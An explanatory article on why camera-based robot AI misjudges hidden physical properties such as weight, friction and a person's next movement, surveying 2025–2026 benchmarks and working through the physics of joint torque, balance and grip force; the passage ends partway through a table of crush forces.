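# How robots misjudge weight, grip and human movement, and how such errors are caught

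## What can a camera not tell a robot about a carton, a tool or a person?

A robot that carries goods, uses tools or works near people has to account for how heavy things are, how easily they slide and how fast they are moving. Most of the AI models that now steer robots rely on cameras to perceive their surroundings. They are good at naming what an image contains, but identifying an object correctly does not establish how much it weighs. A robot can therefore recognise everything in front of it and still drop a load or run into someone.

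A warehouse robot's software can label a closed carton correctly and find its edges to the millimetre, but the image doesn't show whether the carton holds packing foam or printer paper. When a robot picks up a hammer by the end of the handle, its two-fingered grip looks firm in the image, but the heavy head is far enough from the fingers that the hammer can turn between them once the arm swings. In a care home, a wheeled robot accurately locates a resident and plans a path on the assumption that the resident will keep walking, but the resident stops mid-step. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives a harder version of this case, in which the robot has to judge whether a hitch in a resident's stride is normal for that person or a sign of a coming stumble.

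### Identity, location and physical state

Robots make errors about what a thing is, where it is, and what physical state it is in. A robot that mistakes a stapler for a water bottle is wrong about identity. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues put mirrors into their scenes in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), some robots appeared to reach for reflections, which is an error about location. Physical state means the facts about an object or person at a given moment other than appearance, such as mass, contact, motion and load. The errors involving the carton, the hammer and the resident are all about physical state.

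A hidden property is a physical property that the available images do not determine, so whether a property is hidden depends on the images. The weight of a closed carton is hidden in a photograph of it on a shelf, but much less hidden in a video of a worker lifting it off a pallet, because the load changes how the worker moves.

More training data helps with some of these errors and does little for others. Rezvani (2026), in *Why physical AI 2.0 needs a reality check*, separates difficult cases from poorly observed ones. In a poorly observed case, the sensors never captured the relevant fact, so a model cannot recover it by analysing the frames for longer. Rezvani heads Atomathic, a company that develops software for this problem, so the article's proposed remedy, a separate layer for "physical state recovery", is close to a sales pitch. But the distinction holds without the remedy, since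 a sharper photograph of a carton still shows only the cardboard.

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts robot failures differently, using categories from the psychology of human error. A mistake is a wrong plan, a lapse is a plan lost midway (the robot freezes), and a slip is a sound plan that fails mechanically. Roboticists more often use "slip" for the sliding or turning of a held object relative to the gripper, and the word has that meaning from here on. In the study, 326 people watched videos of an arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash, and bet on its success before and after. On a scale from −5 to 5, confidence fell by 3.4 points when the arm fumbled the bottle. It hardly changed when the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the participants who saw that video took it for a success.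 The statistical evidence for a difference between failure types was weak, but the pattern suggests that onlookers quickly notice a physical failure once it has happened. Beforehand, they have little to notice, because the labels and boxes on the robot's camera feed are all correct.

### Why one picture fits many weights

Mass is density times volume, $m = \rho V$. A carton of 40 × 30 × 30 cm has a volume of 0.036 cubic metres, which a good depth camera can measure closely. Loose packing foam has a density of about 6 kg per cubic metre, so a carton full of it weighs about 0.2 kg, excluding the cardboard. Paper has a density of about 800 kg per cubic metre, so the same carton full of paper weighs nearly 30 kg, more than a hundred times as much. Both cartons, and cartons of any weight between them, can look the same in a photograph. Better vision can reduce the error in $V$, but nearly all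 of the uncertainty is in $\rho$. The outside of the carton also doesn't show where the centre of mass lies, which depends on how someone packed it.

A camera cannot see friction, which depends on both surfaces in contact and whatever lies between them. The friction coefficient is the ratio of the greatest sideways force a contact can bear to the force pressing the surfaces together, and a film of oil or dust too thin for the camera to resolve can change it. Stiffness, the force needed to compress an object by a given distance, is not visible until something compresses the object. A full plastic bottle and an empty one with the cap on can look the same until they are squeezed. During a grasp, the fingers also cover the point of contact, and two rigid fingers on a rigid handle look the same whether they press with 5 newtons or 50.

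A robot can estimate a person's speed from a short video, but not from a single frame. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 0.7 metres in half a second. But the video shows only the steps already taken, and the next step depends on muscle forces that the person has yet to apply.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, built this ambiguity into a set of simulations. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along the same horizontal path each time while the researchers vary the floor's friction, which determines whether the wall slides or tips over. In another, the arm uses the same controlled motion to pour liquids as thin as water or as thick as honey. Such scenes alone do not determine the physics, because different physical systems can produce identical or nearly identical images and then respond differently to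 the same push. Thorpe and colleagues accept that rich interaction, targeted measurements or strong prior knowledge may resolve the ambiguity, but ordinary training on video often supplies too little of these. The training method in *OneWorld* (2026) starts several simulated scenes from the same visible state but gives them different hidden physics, so a model cannot tell them apart from the still picture and has to learn the difference from what happens when the robot acts.

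Some models do estimate mass and friction from a single image. *PhysVGGT* (2026) describes a model that predicts a friction coefficient for every pixel and a mass for every object, then uses them to calculate the minimum force with which a gripper must squeeze. *Robot Learning from Any Images* (2025) calls recovering a physical scene from a single image "inherently ill-posed", and uses a language model to suggest plausible physical values from the object's category and the visual context.

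A model can learn to estimate weight from appearance because things that look alike tend to be made of similar material. This works well for a solid steel spanner, since spanners of one size differ little in weight. For a closed carton, the model can only give the weight of a typical carton. If cartons of this size weigh 8 kg on average, 8 kg is a sensible guess, but it is forty times the weight of the foam and about 20 kg less than the weight of the paper.

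### What the other sensors add

Besides cameras, a robot arm has joint encoders, which measure the angle of each joint and, from successive readings, its speed. Many arms have torque sensors, which measure the twisting load at a joint or the wrist; others estimate that load from the current in the motors. Roboticists use the term proprioception for a robot's measurement of its own joint positions, speeds and torques. Tactile sensors in the fingers measure pressure, shear or vibration where the robot touches something.

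| Physical quantity | What images can show | What other measurements can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and centre of mass | Outer size, likely material | Joint or wrist torque during a lift; the arm's speed during a push |
| Friction coefficient | Likely material, visible wetness | Sideways force against pressing force when the contact begins to slide |
| Stiffness | Likely material; a dent, if something is already pressing | Finger travel against grip force |
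| Contact and grip force | Whether the fingers look closed | Tactile pressure; torque of the gripper motor |
| Slip | Large movements of the held object | Vibration and shear at the fingertips |
| A person's next movement | Posture and recent speed | Distance and speed from range sensors; force only after a collision |

For objects, the robot can learn almost everything in the right-hand column only by touching them. It therefore has to act on a guess from camera images, because the sensors that could correct that guess provide data only afterwards.

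The division between sensors and properties is looser than the table suggests. *PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's mass and friction coefficient using only the velocity of the arm's tip during one push, whereas most earlier methods needed force sensors, tactile arrays or motion-capture cameras. The movement has to be informative, though. A robot may hold a constant pose perfectly while learning almost nothing about how its load resists acceleration, as the monograph *Physical AI* (2026) explains in its treatment of adaptive control.

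Touch sensors also have limits. According to Newman, some companies have fitted thousands of tactile sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made sensors that small durable enough for heavy use. Combining touch with vision does not always give the right answer either. The model in *ViTacPhys* (2026), trained on human grasps recorded with both, assigned more than 97% of test cases to the right mass class when they resembled its training data, but 49.2% in a harder one-shot test.

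### Which software receives which signal

The sensors feed several kinds of software, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The general-purpose VLMs behind chatbots were not designed specifically for robots, but *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) lists their success at controlling robots among the surprises of the past year. OpenAI's Astra, for example, beat the best specialised policies at manipulation.

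Those specialised policies are mostly vision-language-action policies (VLAs), learned models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) gives RT-2 as an early example. Its developers trained a vision-language model on both web data and recorded robot movements, encoding the movements as tokens, the units a language model processes. The robot can therefore use knowledge from the internet, such as roughly what paper weighs, but that knowledge cannot include the contents of a particular sealed carton. If the policy's only other input is the robot's joint angles, it gets no information about the contents until the arm is already lifting.

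A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, from the scene and the robot's actions. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes it as a learned system that supplies forecasts to a policy, a planner, a simulator or a learning algorithm. Thorpe and colleagues point out that a video forecast reflects mass and friction only as far as the model can infer them from patterns of pixels.

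The low-level controller runs underneath, converting target movements into motor commands many times a second. In humanoid robots it is now often a neural network for the whole body. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) credits such networks, trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), with the fluid gait of recent machines. Because the controller reads the encoders and torques, an unexpectedly heavy carton shows up here first, as a joint that lags behind its target or a motor that strains. But the controller has no representation of cartons, and the VLM that supplied the label may receive no torque signal.

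*Physical AI* recommends that every estimate passed between these layers include its uncertainty, and that lower layers report problems upward as well as accept commands. It gives the example of a position estimate, which downstream modules tend to treat as exact if no uncertainty is stated. The same applies to weight: if a module passes on only "2 kg", a guess from a photograph looks the same as a reading from a scale.

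### Hallucination and silent failure

Researchers often call such errors "hallucinations", but the word has several meanings. In *HEAL* (2025), a study of robots and simulated agents that run on language models, a hallucination is a mention of an object or state that the observed scene does not support. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) and *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* apply the word to generated video that looks fluent but departs from real physics. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines an action hallucination as an action that would violate physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as sending the arm through a solid obstacle.

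"Physical hallucination" is the loosest of these labels. The trade magazine Automation World lists it as a keyword, without defining it, for Barak Or's article *What A Mirror Reveals About Testing Robots* (2026), which is about robots that misread their surroundings and act on the error.

None of these terms fits the carton well. A robot that plans to lift 2 kg and meets 30 kg need not have invented an object, generated a false video or chosen an impossible path. A better fit is "silent failure", which Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review from May, defines as part of a larger scheme for authorising robot actions. A silent failure occurs when the system approves an action although the true physical state does not permit it, or although the evidence at hand is too weak to justify it. Meanwhile everything keeps running, with no crash and no error message. As a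 formula:

$$F_t = \mathbb{I}[\rho_t = \text{authorize}] \cdot \mathbb{I}[(M_t = 0) \lor (V_t = 0)]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lor$ means "or". $\rho_t$ is the decision about the proposed action at time $t$. $M_t$ is 1 if that action would be acceptable given the true state, and $V_t$ is 1 if there is enough evidence to go ahead. $F_t = 1$ means that a silent failure has occurred.

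Suppose an arm may carry at most 10 kg, and its software estimates from a photograph that a closed carton weighs 2 kg and approves the lift. If the carton is full of paper and is too heavy, $M_t = 0$ and the failure is obvious. If it holds foam, the lift succeeds, but the photograph was still poor evidence for the weight, so $V_t = 0$ and the formula gives $F_t = 1$. The second lift was a lucky guess, but counting it as a failure makes sense for a machine that will lift thousands of cartons on the same kind of evidence. The formula is also broader than Or's verbal description, which refers to a system acting with "high apparent confidence". The formula has no term for confidence, so it treats a low-confidence model the same way if its action is carried out.

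As founder and chief executive of State16, Or has a commercial interest in the subject. State16 says in a post that it checks whether a trajectory proposed by an AI model is physically possible before the trajectory reaches the controller. The review's conclusion that the field lacks a complete layer of checks between model and machine therefore deserves some caution, but the definition does not depend on it.

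The robot cannot test $M_t$ while it works, because $M_t$ depends on the true state, which the robot does not know. A simulator can supply the true state, as can an investigation after an accident. $V_t$ can be checked at the time, because it depends on whether the robot has weighed the carton, felt the handle or watched the person recently enough to justify its next movement.

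## How well do current models judge weight and other hidden properties from images?

Some robot software already relies on a vision-language model (VLM) to guess an object's weight. The controller in *CoRAL* (2026) gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an image of the scene and each object's name and estimated pose. GPT-4o estimates the missing values, such as the mass in kilograms and the friction coefficient, which the controller adds to its internal model of the scene.

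### Guessing the mass of household objects

In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLMs estimate mass in kilograms. They filmed about 300 objects from all sides with an iPhone that also measures distances by laser, and weighed nearly all of them on a digital scale accurate to 0.3 g. The objects weigh between about 1 g and 5 kg, with a median of 80 g, a sensible range for a small robot arm. Much of the earlier work used a catalogue of Amazon products, mostly furniture, with a median weight of 12.7 kg.

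The score for each guess is the smaller of two ratios:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{\hat{m}}, \frac{\hat{m}}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the true mass and $\hat{m}$ is the guess. A perfect guess scores 1, and a guess of double or half the true mass scores 0.5. The score is usually called "minimum ratio error", even though higher is better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778. A score of 0.778 on a 100 g object means a guess of about 78 g or 129 g. Both models scored higher than NeRF2Physics, an older method that reconstructs the object in three dimensions and combines its volume with an estimate of the material's density.

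PhysQuantAgent gives the VLM three visual aids. The first draws a box around the object, the second overlays its measured width and height, and the third uses an image generator to show the object cut open. The VLM chooses an aid and then sees the altered image next to the original. With the best single aid for each model, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.754 (width and height) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.806 (box), both small improvements.

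Measured lengths provide a sense of scale that a photograph may lack. *Accelerating Physical Property Reasoning for Augmented Visual Cognition* (2025) points out that without one, a VLM cannot tell a toy car from a real one. Its mass estimate can then be wrong by orders of magnitude. The cut-open drawing raised both scores by almost 0.02, even though the image generator has no more information about the inside of the object than the VLM does. Perhaps the drawing helped because it led the VLM to take into account whether the object was hollow. But the generator sometimes drew things that weren't there, and the VLM then overestimated the mass.

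### Absolute and relative error

Another test reports error in grams. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, had a VLM guess the masses of five objects between 13 g and 963 g from an image, and the guesses were wrong by 151.5 g on average. How bad that is depends on the object. Suppose a model overestimates both the lightest and the heaviest of these objects by 150 g:

| | Light object | Heavy object |
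|---|---|---|
| True mass | 13 g | 963 g |
| Guess | 163 g | 1,113 g |
| Absolute error | 150 g | 150 g |
| Relative error | 1,154% | 16% |
| Ratio score | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The force needed to hold an object between two fingers is proportional to its mass. A robot that set its grip from these guesses would squeeze the light object more than twelve times as hard as necessary and the heavy one only 16% too hard. An arm's payload limit is a number of kilograms, so the absolute error matters more for staying within it, and an error of 150 g will rarely make a difference.

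Relative error also treats high and low guesses differently. A low guess can be wrong by at most 100%, while a high guess has no such limit. A model could therefore reduce its average relative error by guessing low, but a robot relying on those guesses might grip objects too weakly and drop them. The ratio score avoids this problem.

### The usual weight of such an object

In Lin and colleagues' test, the VLM greatly overestimated the mass of an empty can. Most cans in photographs and product listings are full, and an empty one can look just the same. The VLM can estimate roughly what a can of drink weighs, but it has no way to tell that this one is empty. *AutoPhyX* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally: VLMs can produce physical values that suit a kind of object, but they are poorly calibrated for a particular object.

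An average score can hide this error almost completely. Suppose 90 of 100 identical-looking cans are full and weigh 350 g, and the other 10 are empty and weigh 15 g. A model that answers "350 g" every time scores 1 on each full can and 0.04 on each empty one, for an average of 0.904. That is better than either Gemini model did on household objects, even though the model identified none of the empty cans. The scores of around 0.8 in PhysQuantAgent are therefore good evidence that VLMs know what ordinary things weigh, but weak evidence that they would notice one with an unusual weight.

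Solid and hollow parts also mislead models. In *Phys2Real* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had to estimate the centre of mass of a 3D-printed, T-shaped block with a metal weight at the top. It put the centre of mass at 4.0 cm on the scale used, too close to the geometric centre; the true position was 6.0 cm. In one answer, GPT-5 treated the T as two plain rectangles and then added the metal. Even without the metal weight, it estimated 2.0 cm, against a true 3.4 cm.

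Over five images with five queries each, GPT-5's answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, less than half the actual error of 2 cm. The answers agreed fairly well because they were based on the same wrong assumption. This is a problem for some systems that ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability.

*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models need to see an object to answer questions about it by masking that object in the image. Of 31 models that accept video, 12 did better with the object masked. Most of these 12 were among the larger models in the study, with more than 13 billion parameters. A large language model can give a sensible answer about the mass of a board game without seeing it, based on the text it was trained on.

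### Missing information or a hard question?

A low score on a physics test does not by itself show that the image lacked the answer. *PAC Bench*, from June 2025, illustrates the problem. In it, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) tested VLMs on three kinds of knowledge that a robot needs before it acts:

- properties, such as whether an object is light, medium or heavy
- affordances, meaning the actions an object allows, such as stacking or sitting
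- constraints, such as a block that the robot can't pick up because another block rests on it

The benchmark has more than 30,000 annotations. Its images include web photographs, views from a humanoid robot and simulated scenes.

The results were poor. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best at judging weight from the web photographs, classifying 40.8% correctly, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the best on the robot's images, with 59.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified 4.4% and 43.3% correctly. For most kinds of object, most models named no correct affordances, and almost none named all of them. On constraints, all but two of the 17 models averaged below 20%.

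Some of these scores are too low to be measuring physical understanding. A model that picked at random from three weight classes would be right a third of the time, so GPT-4.1's 4.4% suggests that the model and the human annotators used the classes differently, or that something went wrong with the answer format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on colour in the web photographs, even though colour is visible. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests of newer models described here use different questions. PAC Bench is best read as an early warning, and its figures are weak evidence of how well a model in late 2026 would judge weight.

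In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) built a test that avoids this ambiguity. Five participants handled everyday objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a sensor glove on the right hand. The glove has 132 pressure sensors and five bend sensors, and takes about 98 readings a second. The researchers cut 75 minutes of handling into 900 clips covering 11 tasks, such as judging how full a bottle is, how tight a cap is and how well inflated a ball is. The test has 900 absolute questions, which are about one clip ("how tightly is the cap screwed on?"), and 4,102 relative questions, which compare two clips ("which pillow is softer?").

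Each clip belongs to Tier A if the video shows the property in question, such as the liquid in a transparent bottle, and to Tier B if it doesn't, as with an opaque bottle. The question and answer options are the same for both kinds of bottle, so only the visibility of the liquid changes. Averaged over the four models tested, accuracy was about 69% for transparent bottles and 50% for opaque ones. On its own, the 50% score could have meant that the models misunderstood the question, couldn't compare two clips, or lacked the necessary information. Since they could do the task when the liquid was visible, the missing information explains the drop.

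The same gap appears over all the relative questions, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model, without extra training | Tier A, video | Tier B, video | Tier B, video and touch | How often it chose the second clip (Tier B, video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 70.6% | 50.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.3% | 49.8% | 62.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.6% | 50.8% | 66.9% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.1% | 48.7% | 68.7% | 71.9% |
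| Average | 66.4% | 49.8% | 62.9% | 69.9% |

The last column shows how the models answered when they had no information to base a choice on. The correct answers were split almost evenly between the first and second clips, but three of the four models chose the second clip more than 70% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the clips, the models chose the same clip again in only 32% to 49% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

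One weakness of the design is that only five of the twelve properties scored have both Tier A and Tier B clips, though the gap is wider within those five, at 66.4% for Tier A against 45.9% for Tier B. Another is that one author assigned all the tiers. After checking categories with suspicious scores, the team moved a semi-transparent amber bottle from Tier A to Tier B because no liquid line was visible in any frame they inspected. That was reasonable, but moving a low-scoring category out of Tier A also widens the gap. A comparison of metal mesh with solid board narrows it by lowering the Tier A average, since every model picked the wrong surface more often than not, though it was in plain view. The Tier A questions were not hard, since Qwen3.5-9B answered 99.5% of them correctly after training on examples.

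### Touch readings as text

The fourth column of the table comes from a method that Zeng and colleagues call Tactile-as-Prompt. A program reduces the glove's readings for each clip to 34 statistics, such as peak force, contact area, vibration in several frequency bands and wrist steadiness. It writes them with plain names and units as a line of text, which goes into the prompt with the video frames and the question. The VLM needs no extra training, so the method also works with commercial models whose internals are not public.

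Adding touch text to the video raised average accuracy on Tier B from 49.8% to 62.9%. Touch text alone gave a higher average of 68.7%. The cause is unclear, but video frames that didn't contain the answer evidently lowered accuracy somewhat.

Qwen3.5-9B, trained on data from four participants and tested on the fifth, reached 73.1% accuracy with video and touch. To check that the model was using the touch readings, the researchers gave it the text of readings from a different clip, and accuracy fell by 13 points. Touch helped most where an object pushes back against the hand, adding 29.8 points for ball inflation, 17.0 for pillow filling and 16.1 for the fill level of bottles. It did not help detect whether a phone was vibrating, because the glove takes 98 readings a second and so cannot register vibrations faster than about 49 per second.

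The method helped much less with absolute questions. Without extra training, adding touch data raised the average on Tier B from 50.2% to 51.1%, and the trained model's 3.2-point gain was not statistically significant. Comparing peak forces shows which of two balls is firmer, but judging whether either ball is firm requires a reference for the sensor's normal readings. Estimating mass in grams poses the same difficulty, and in Lin and colleagues' test, adding the arm's torque readings did not significantly improve a VLM's estimates. Comparisons can still be useful if the robot has handled a similar object of known weight.

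### When visual clues help and when they mislead

Appearance carries some information about hidden properties, and the best evidence of this comes from TouchBench. After the same training but with video alone, Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.4% on Tier B, up from chance. Its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 81.6% at telling real fruit from fake, and from 41.7% to 87.5% on one pair of materials hidden under the hand, although this last result rests on only 24 comparisons.

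Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use indirect visual signs. In one task, for example, the model judges how many elastic bands a person is stretching. The bands overlap, so the video doesn't show how many there are, but a thicker bundle usually contains more bands. A human checker who relied on thickness got 13 of 16 comparisons right.

This kind of clue is dependable because the hidden property causes it. More bands make a thicker bundle in any kitchen, and a heavy load makes a cardboard box sag. Other clues hold only for particular objects. If the fake apple in the training clips is shinier than the real one, a model can learn to look for shine, which won't help if the next fake apple is dull. To test for this, the researchers recorded 225 more clips with new objects and a new user. On these clips, the video-only model scored 64.1% on Tier B comparisons, or 59.1% if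 every property counts equally. It scored 55.1% on absolute questions, compared with 47.1% for chance. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over to new objects, but not enough for a robot to rely on it safely.

Guessing from appearance works better for friction than for mass. The single-image model in *PhysVGGT* estimated friction coefficients on 13 real scenes with an average error of 0.102, about half that of OpenAI's older GPT-4V (0.209). Its ratio score was 0.831, compared with 0.655 for mass on the Amazon catalogue. For its training data, a VLM assigned each part of an object to one of 12 materials, and the friction coefficient came from a table of standard values for those materials rather than from measurements. The baseline prompt in *PhysGS* (2025), written for GPT-4V and GPT-5, similarly has the model name the dominant material in the photograph, then estimate its friction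 and stiffness.

This is the usual-weight method applied to materials. It succeeds more often because material tends to show on the surface and the range of possible answers is much narrower. Friction coefficients for everyday dry materials mostly lie between about 0.2 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.45 would rarely score below 0.44. The masses in Yokomizo and colleagues' collection differ by a factor of about 5,000, so no single answer would be close for all of them. However, a table of materials has no entry for an oily wooden handle. *PhysVGGT* lists misleading appearance as a limitation and suggests adding other sensors.

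Newer and larger models still judge density and stiffness poorly. Cavada and colleagues tested 54 openly available VLMs, along with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, on simulations of scanned household objects falling and colliding in reconstructions of real places. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%. On average, models named the material correctly 42.6% of the time, but their accuracy on numerical properties such as density and stiffness was only 23.6% to 34.0%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 scored highest overall but showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Among the open models, the best beat the 49th-ranked by only 13 points on questions about materials, compared with 20 to 50 points on topics such as space and viewpoint.

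Some of those questions may have been impossible to answer by looking. The researchers simulated the same scanned object with several stiffness values, and two versions can look identical until something hits them. Models did better on soft objects, which visibly deform on impact.

### Clues that a robot sees but does not use

The tests described above used VLMs. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) examined an additional weakness of VLAs in seven widely used policies. Xu recorded each network's internal activity as it processed an instruction such as "pick up the mug", then trained a simple classifier to read the object's properties from that activity. The classifier could use the activity for the object's name to pick the heavier of two objects 19 percentage points more often than chance. It did far better on the object's general category (41 points above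 chance) and its material (37 points).

The labels in this test came from GPT-4.1, which compared objects by name alone, so the test covered only the usual weight of objects such as a mug or an apple. The classifier detected only a faint signal even for this. Training on robot data weakened the signal by 8 points relative to the original VLMs in the language part of the network, but strengthened it by the same amount in the part that processes camera images.

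Xu then made containers heavier in a simulator and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. In one trial, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy had to move a white mug. Xu drew coffee in the mug and raised its mass from 16.5 g to 186.1 g, and the mug fell from the gripper. Across 23 tasks and six policies, most policies lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the original ones, and their success rates fell. Three policies changed their movements, but in response to the new wording or the changed pixels rather than the mass.

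The training data may explain part of this. In this simulator, LIBERO, every object normally has the same density, 100 kg per cubic metre, which is a tenth of water's. A policy trained there can learn that bigger objects are heavier, but its training never includes two mugs of the same size with different weights. The coffee was visible to the camera, but nothing in the training had linked it to extra weight.

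## How does a wrong estimate of weight or friction become a dropped, crushed or toppling object?

A wrong estimate of a carton's weight becomes a problem when the robot takes the load from the shelf. The robot's joints then need enough torque to hold the carton up, its gripper needs enough force to keep hold of it, and a legged robot also has to keep its balance.

### Torque at the joints

To hold a mass $m$ at a horizontal distance $r$ from a joint, the motor has to supply a torque of $mgr$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Many controllers calculate this torque in advance from the estimated payload. If the estimate is wrong by $\Delta m$, the torque is wrong by

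$$\Delta\tau = \Delta m \, g \, r$$

For an error of 10 kg at 0.8 m, that is about 78 newton metres.

When a robot underestimates a load, feedback has to supply the missing torque. A simple position controller acts like a spring, pushing harder the further the joint is from its target. If the stiffness is 1,000 newton metres per radian, the joint sags by 4.5 degrees before the motor supplies the missing torque, leaving the hand 6 cm too low, which is enough to catch a carton on the edge of a shelf. Many controllers also have an integral term, which keeps adding torque until the sag disappears. But if the carton then slips out of the gripper, the added torque throws the empty arm upwards.

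An overestimate has the same effect from the start. Suppose the robot assumes that a closed carton weighs 8 kg, the typical weight in the earlier example, but the carton holds only foam. The shoulder then applies about 61 newton metres too much torque, and the arm jerks up past its target. If the carton holds paper, 8 kg is an underestimate and the shoulder applies about 160 newton metres too little. That shortfall is more than many arms have in reserve, so the arm stalls or shuts down with a fault.

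Sometimes a robot should not lift an object at all. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, has to move a 14.9 kg shipping case. Lifting it would put 7.45 kg on each arm, but each is rated for only 3 kg. The robot instead learns to rock the case forward with its hands on the sides while the floor carries the weight. A photograph of the closed case would not have shown that it was too heavy to lift. Bild, in *Need a Spot, Robot?*, describes a small humanoid that makes a few trial lifts and leaves the box alone if there is no safe way to lift it.

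The position of the weight matters too. If a 10 kg carton has its centre of mass 10 cm to one side of the gripper, the carton twists the robot's wrist with a torque of about 10 newton metres. The carton tilts, and a corner can knock over whatever stands next to it.

An object can also topple without leaving the floor. When a robot pushes a box of depth $b$ at height $h$, the box tips instead of sliding if

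$$\mu > \frac{b}{2h}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between box and floor and the centre of mass lies in the middle. The G1's shipping case is 35 cm deep and 82 cm tall. Pushed at half its height, it slides if $\mu$ is below about 0.43 and tips if it is higher. A robot that assumes 0.3 on a floor where the true value is 0.5 will therefore push the case over.

### Balance

A humanoid can fall along with its load. When it stands still, the combined centre of mass of robot and load has to stay above the area its feet cover. A load of mass $m$ at a distance $d$ in front of a robot of mass $M$ moves that centre forward by

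$$\Delta x = \frac{m\,d}{M+m}$$

A 6 kg box held 35 cm in front of a 35 kg robot shifts their combined centre of mass forward by 5.1 cm. If the controller assumes the box weighs 2 kg, it leans the robot back only enough to offset 1.9 cm, which leaves the centre of mass 3.2 cm too far forward.

Movement makes the error more dangerous. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots*, use the capture point, the spot on the ground over which the robot would need support in order to come to rest:

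$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/z}}$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $v$ its speed and $z$ its height. At a height of 0.7 m and a forward speed of 0.3 m/s, the second term adds 8 cm. With the 3.2 cm from the wrong weight, the capture point lies about 11 cm in front of the middle of the feet. If the feet are 20 cm long, that is just beyond the toes, so the robot must step or fall.

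In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues' robot tipped forward and collapsed under an unknown load when it used a standard controller. It stayed up with a controller that corrects the leg torques whenever the capture point drifts. The robot also planned its posture differently in that run, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. A real humanoid using the new controller lifted 7 kg and 10 kg and walked for 15 seconds with 7 kg, but the experiments include no hardware run of the standard controller.

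*SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two controllers on a real G1, which had to lift a box, carry it and put it down. The basic policy succeeded in all nine trials with a 2 kg box, five of nine with 4 kg and two of nine with 6 kg. At 6 kg it got the box off its support six times, so four of the seven failures came after the lift, when the robot lost its grip, its torso went out of line or it lost its balance. With an added module that estimates the load from the robot's recent movements, the policy succeeded in 26 of 27 trials. Each combination of weight and height was tested only three times, but the difference is large. In simulation, the basic policy had succeeded with the 4 kg box in 29 of 30 trials, so the problem barely showed up there.

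A robot carrying a heavy box may well lose its grip before it loses its balance. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a G1 lifted an 8 kg box but repeatedly dropped it and completed none of three trials. Some runs ended when the motors overheated and shut down. The most common failure with heavy boxes was a lost grasp, and instability during the carry was less of a problem.

Extra weight can help with balance. A tightrope walker's pole gives the walker a mass to push against, and Song, Peng and Kim (2026) find a similar effect in humanoids in *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass*. They calculate a "critical mass" at which a robot can recover from the largest disturbances. But their equations of motion include the object's mass, so a robot can plan around this benefit only if it knows that mass.

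### Between slipping and crushing

Two fingers hold an object by friction. If each presses with a force $N$, each can bear a load of at most $\mu N$ along the surface. Together they have to carry the object's weight, plus the force needed to accelerate it upwards at $a$:

$$2\mu N \ge m(g+a)$$

For a 1 kg object, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and an upward acceleration of 2 m/s², each finger has to press with about 12 newtons. If the surface is wet and the friction coefficient halves, each finger needs about 24 newtons. Doubling the mass also doubles the required force. Braking during a downward movement is also an upward acceleration, so an object that did not slip during the lift can slip when the robot puts it down too abruptly.

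A safety margin can handle moderate errors. If the robot squeezes 1.5 times as hard as the formula requires, the 1 kg object stays in place until the friction coefficient falls below 0.33. That margin covers an error of 0.1, about the average for *PhysVGGT*'s estimates from single images, but it does not cover the wet surface. No sensible margin can cover a closed carton whose contents might weigh 0.2 kg or nearly 30 kg.

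Squeezing harder also has a limit, because the object may break. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, calculated the range for objects in a simulated two-finger gripper, using published data on materials such as eggshell and paperboard:

| Object | Force per finger needed to lift it | Force per finger that damages it (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut | 0.10 N | 63.5 N | 648 |
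| Strawberry | 0.15 N | 6.4 N | 42 |
| Boiled potato | 0.63 N | 8.2 N | 13 |
| Egg | 0.43 N | 5.1 N | 12 |
| Paper cup | 0.57 N | 3.2 N | 5.6 |

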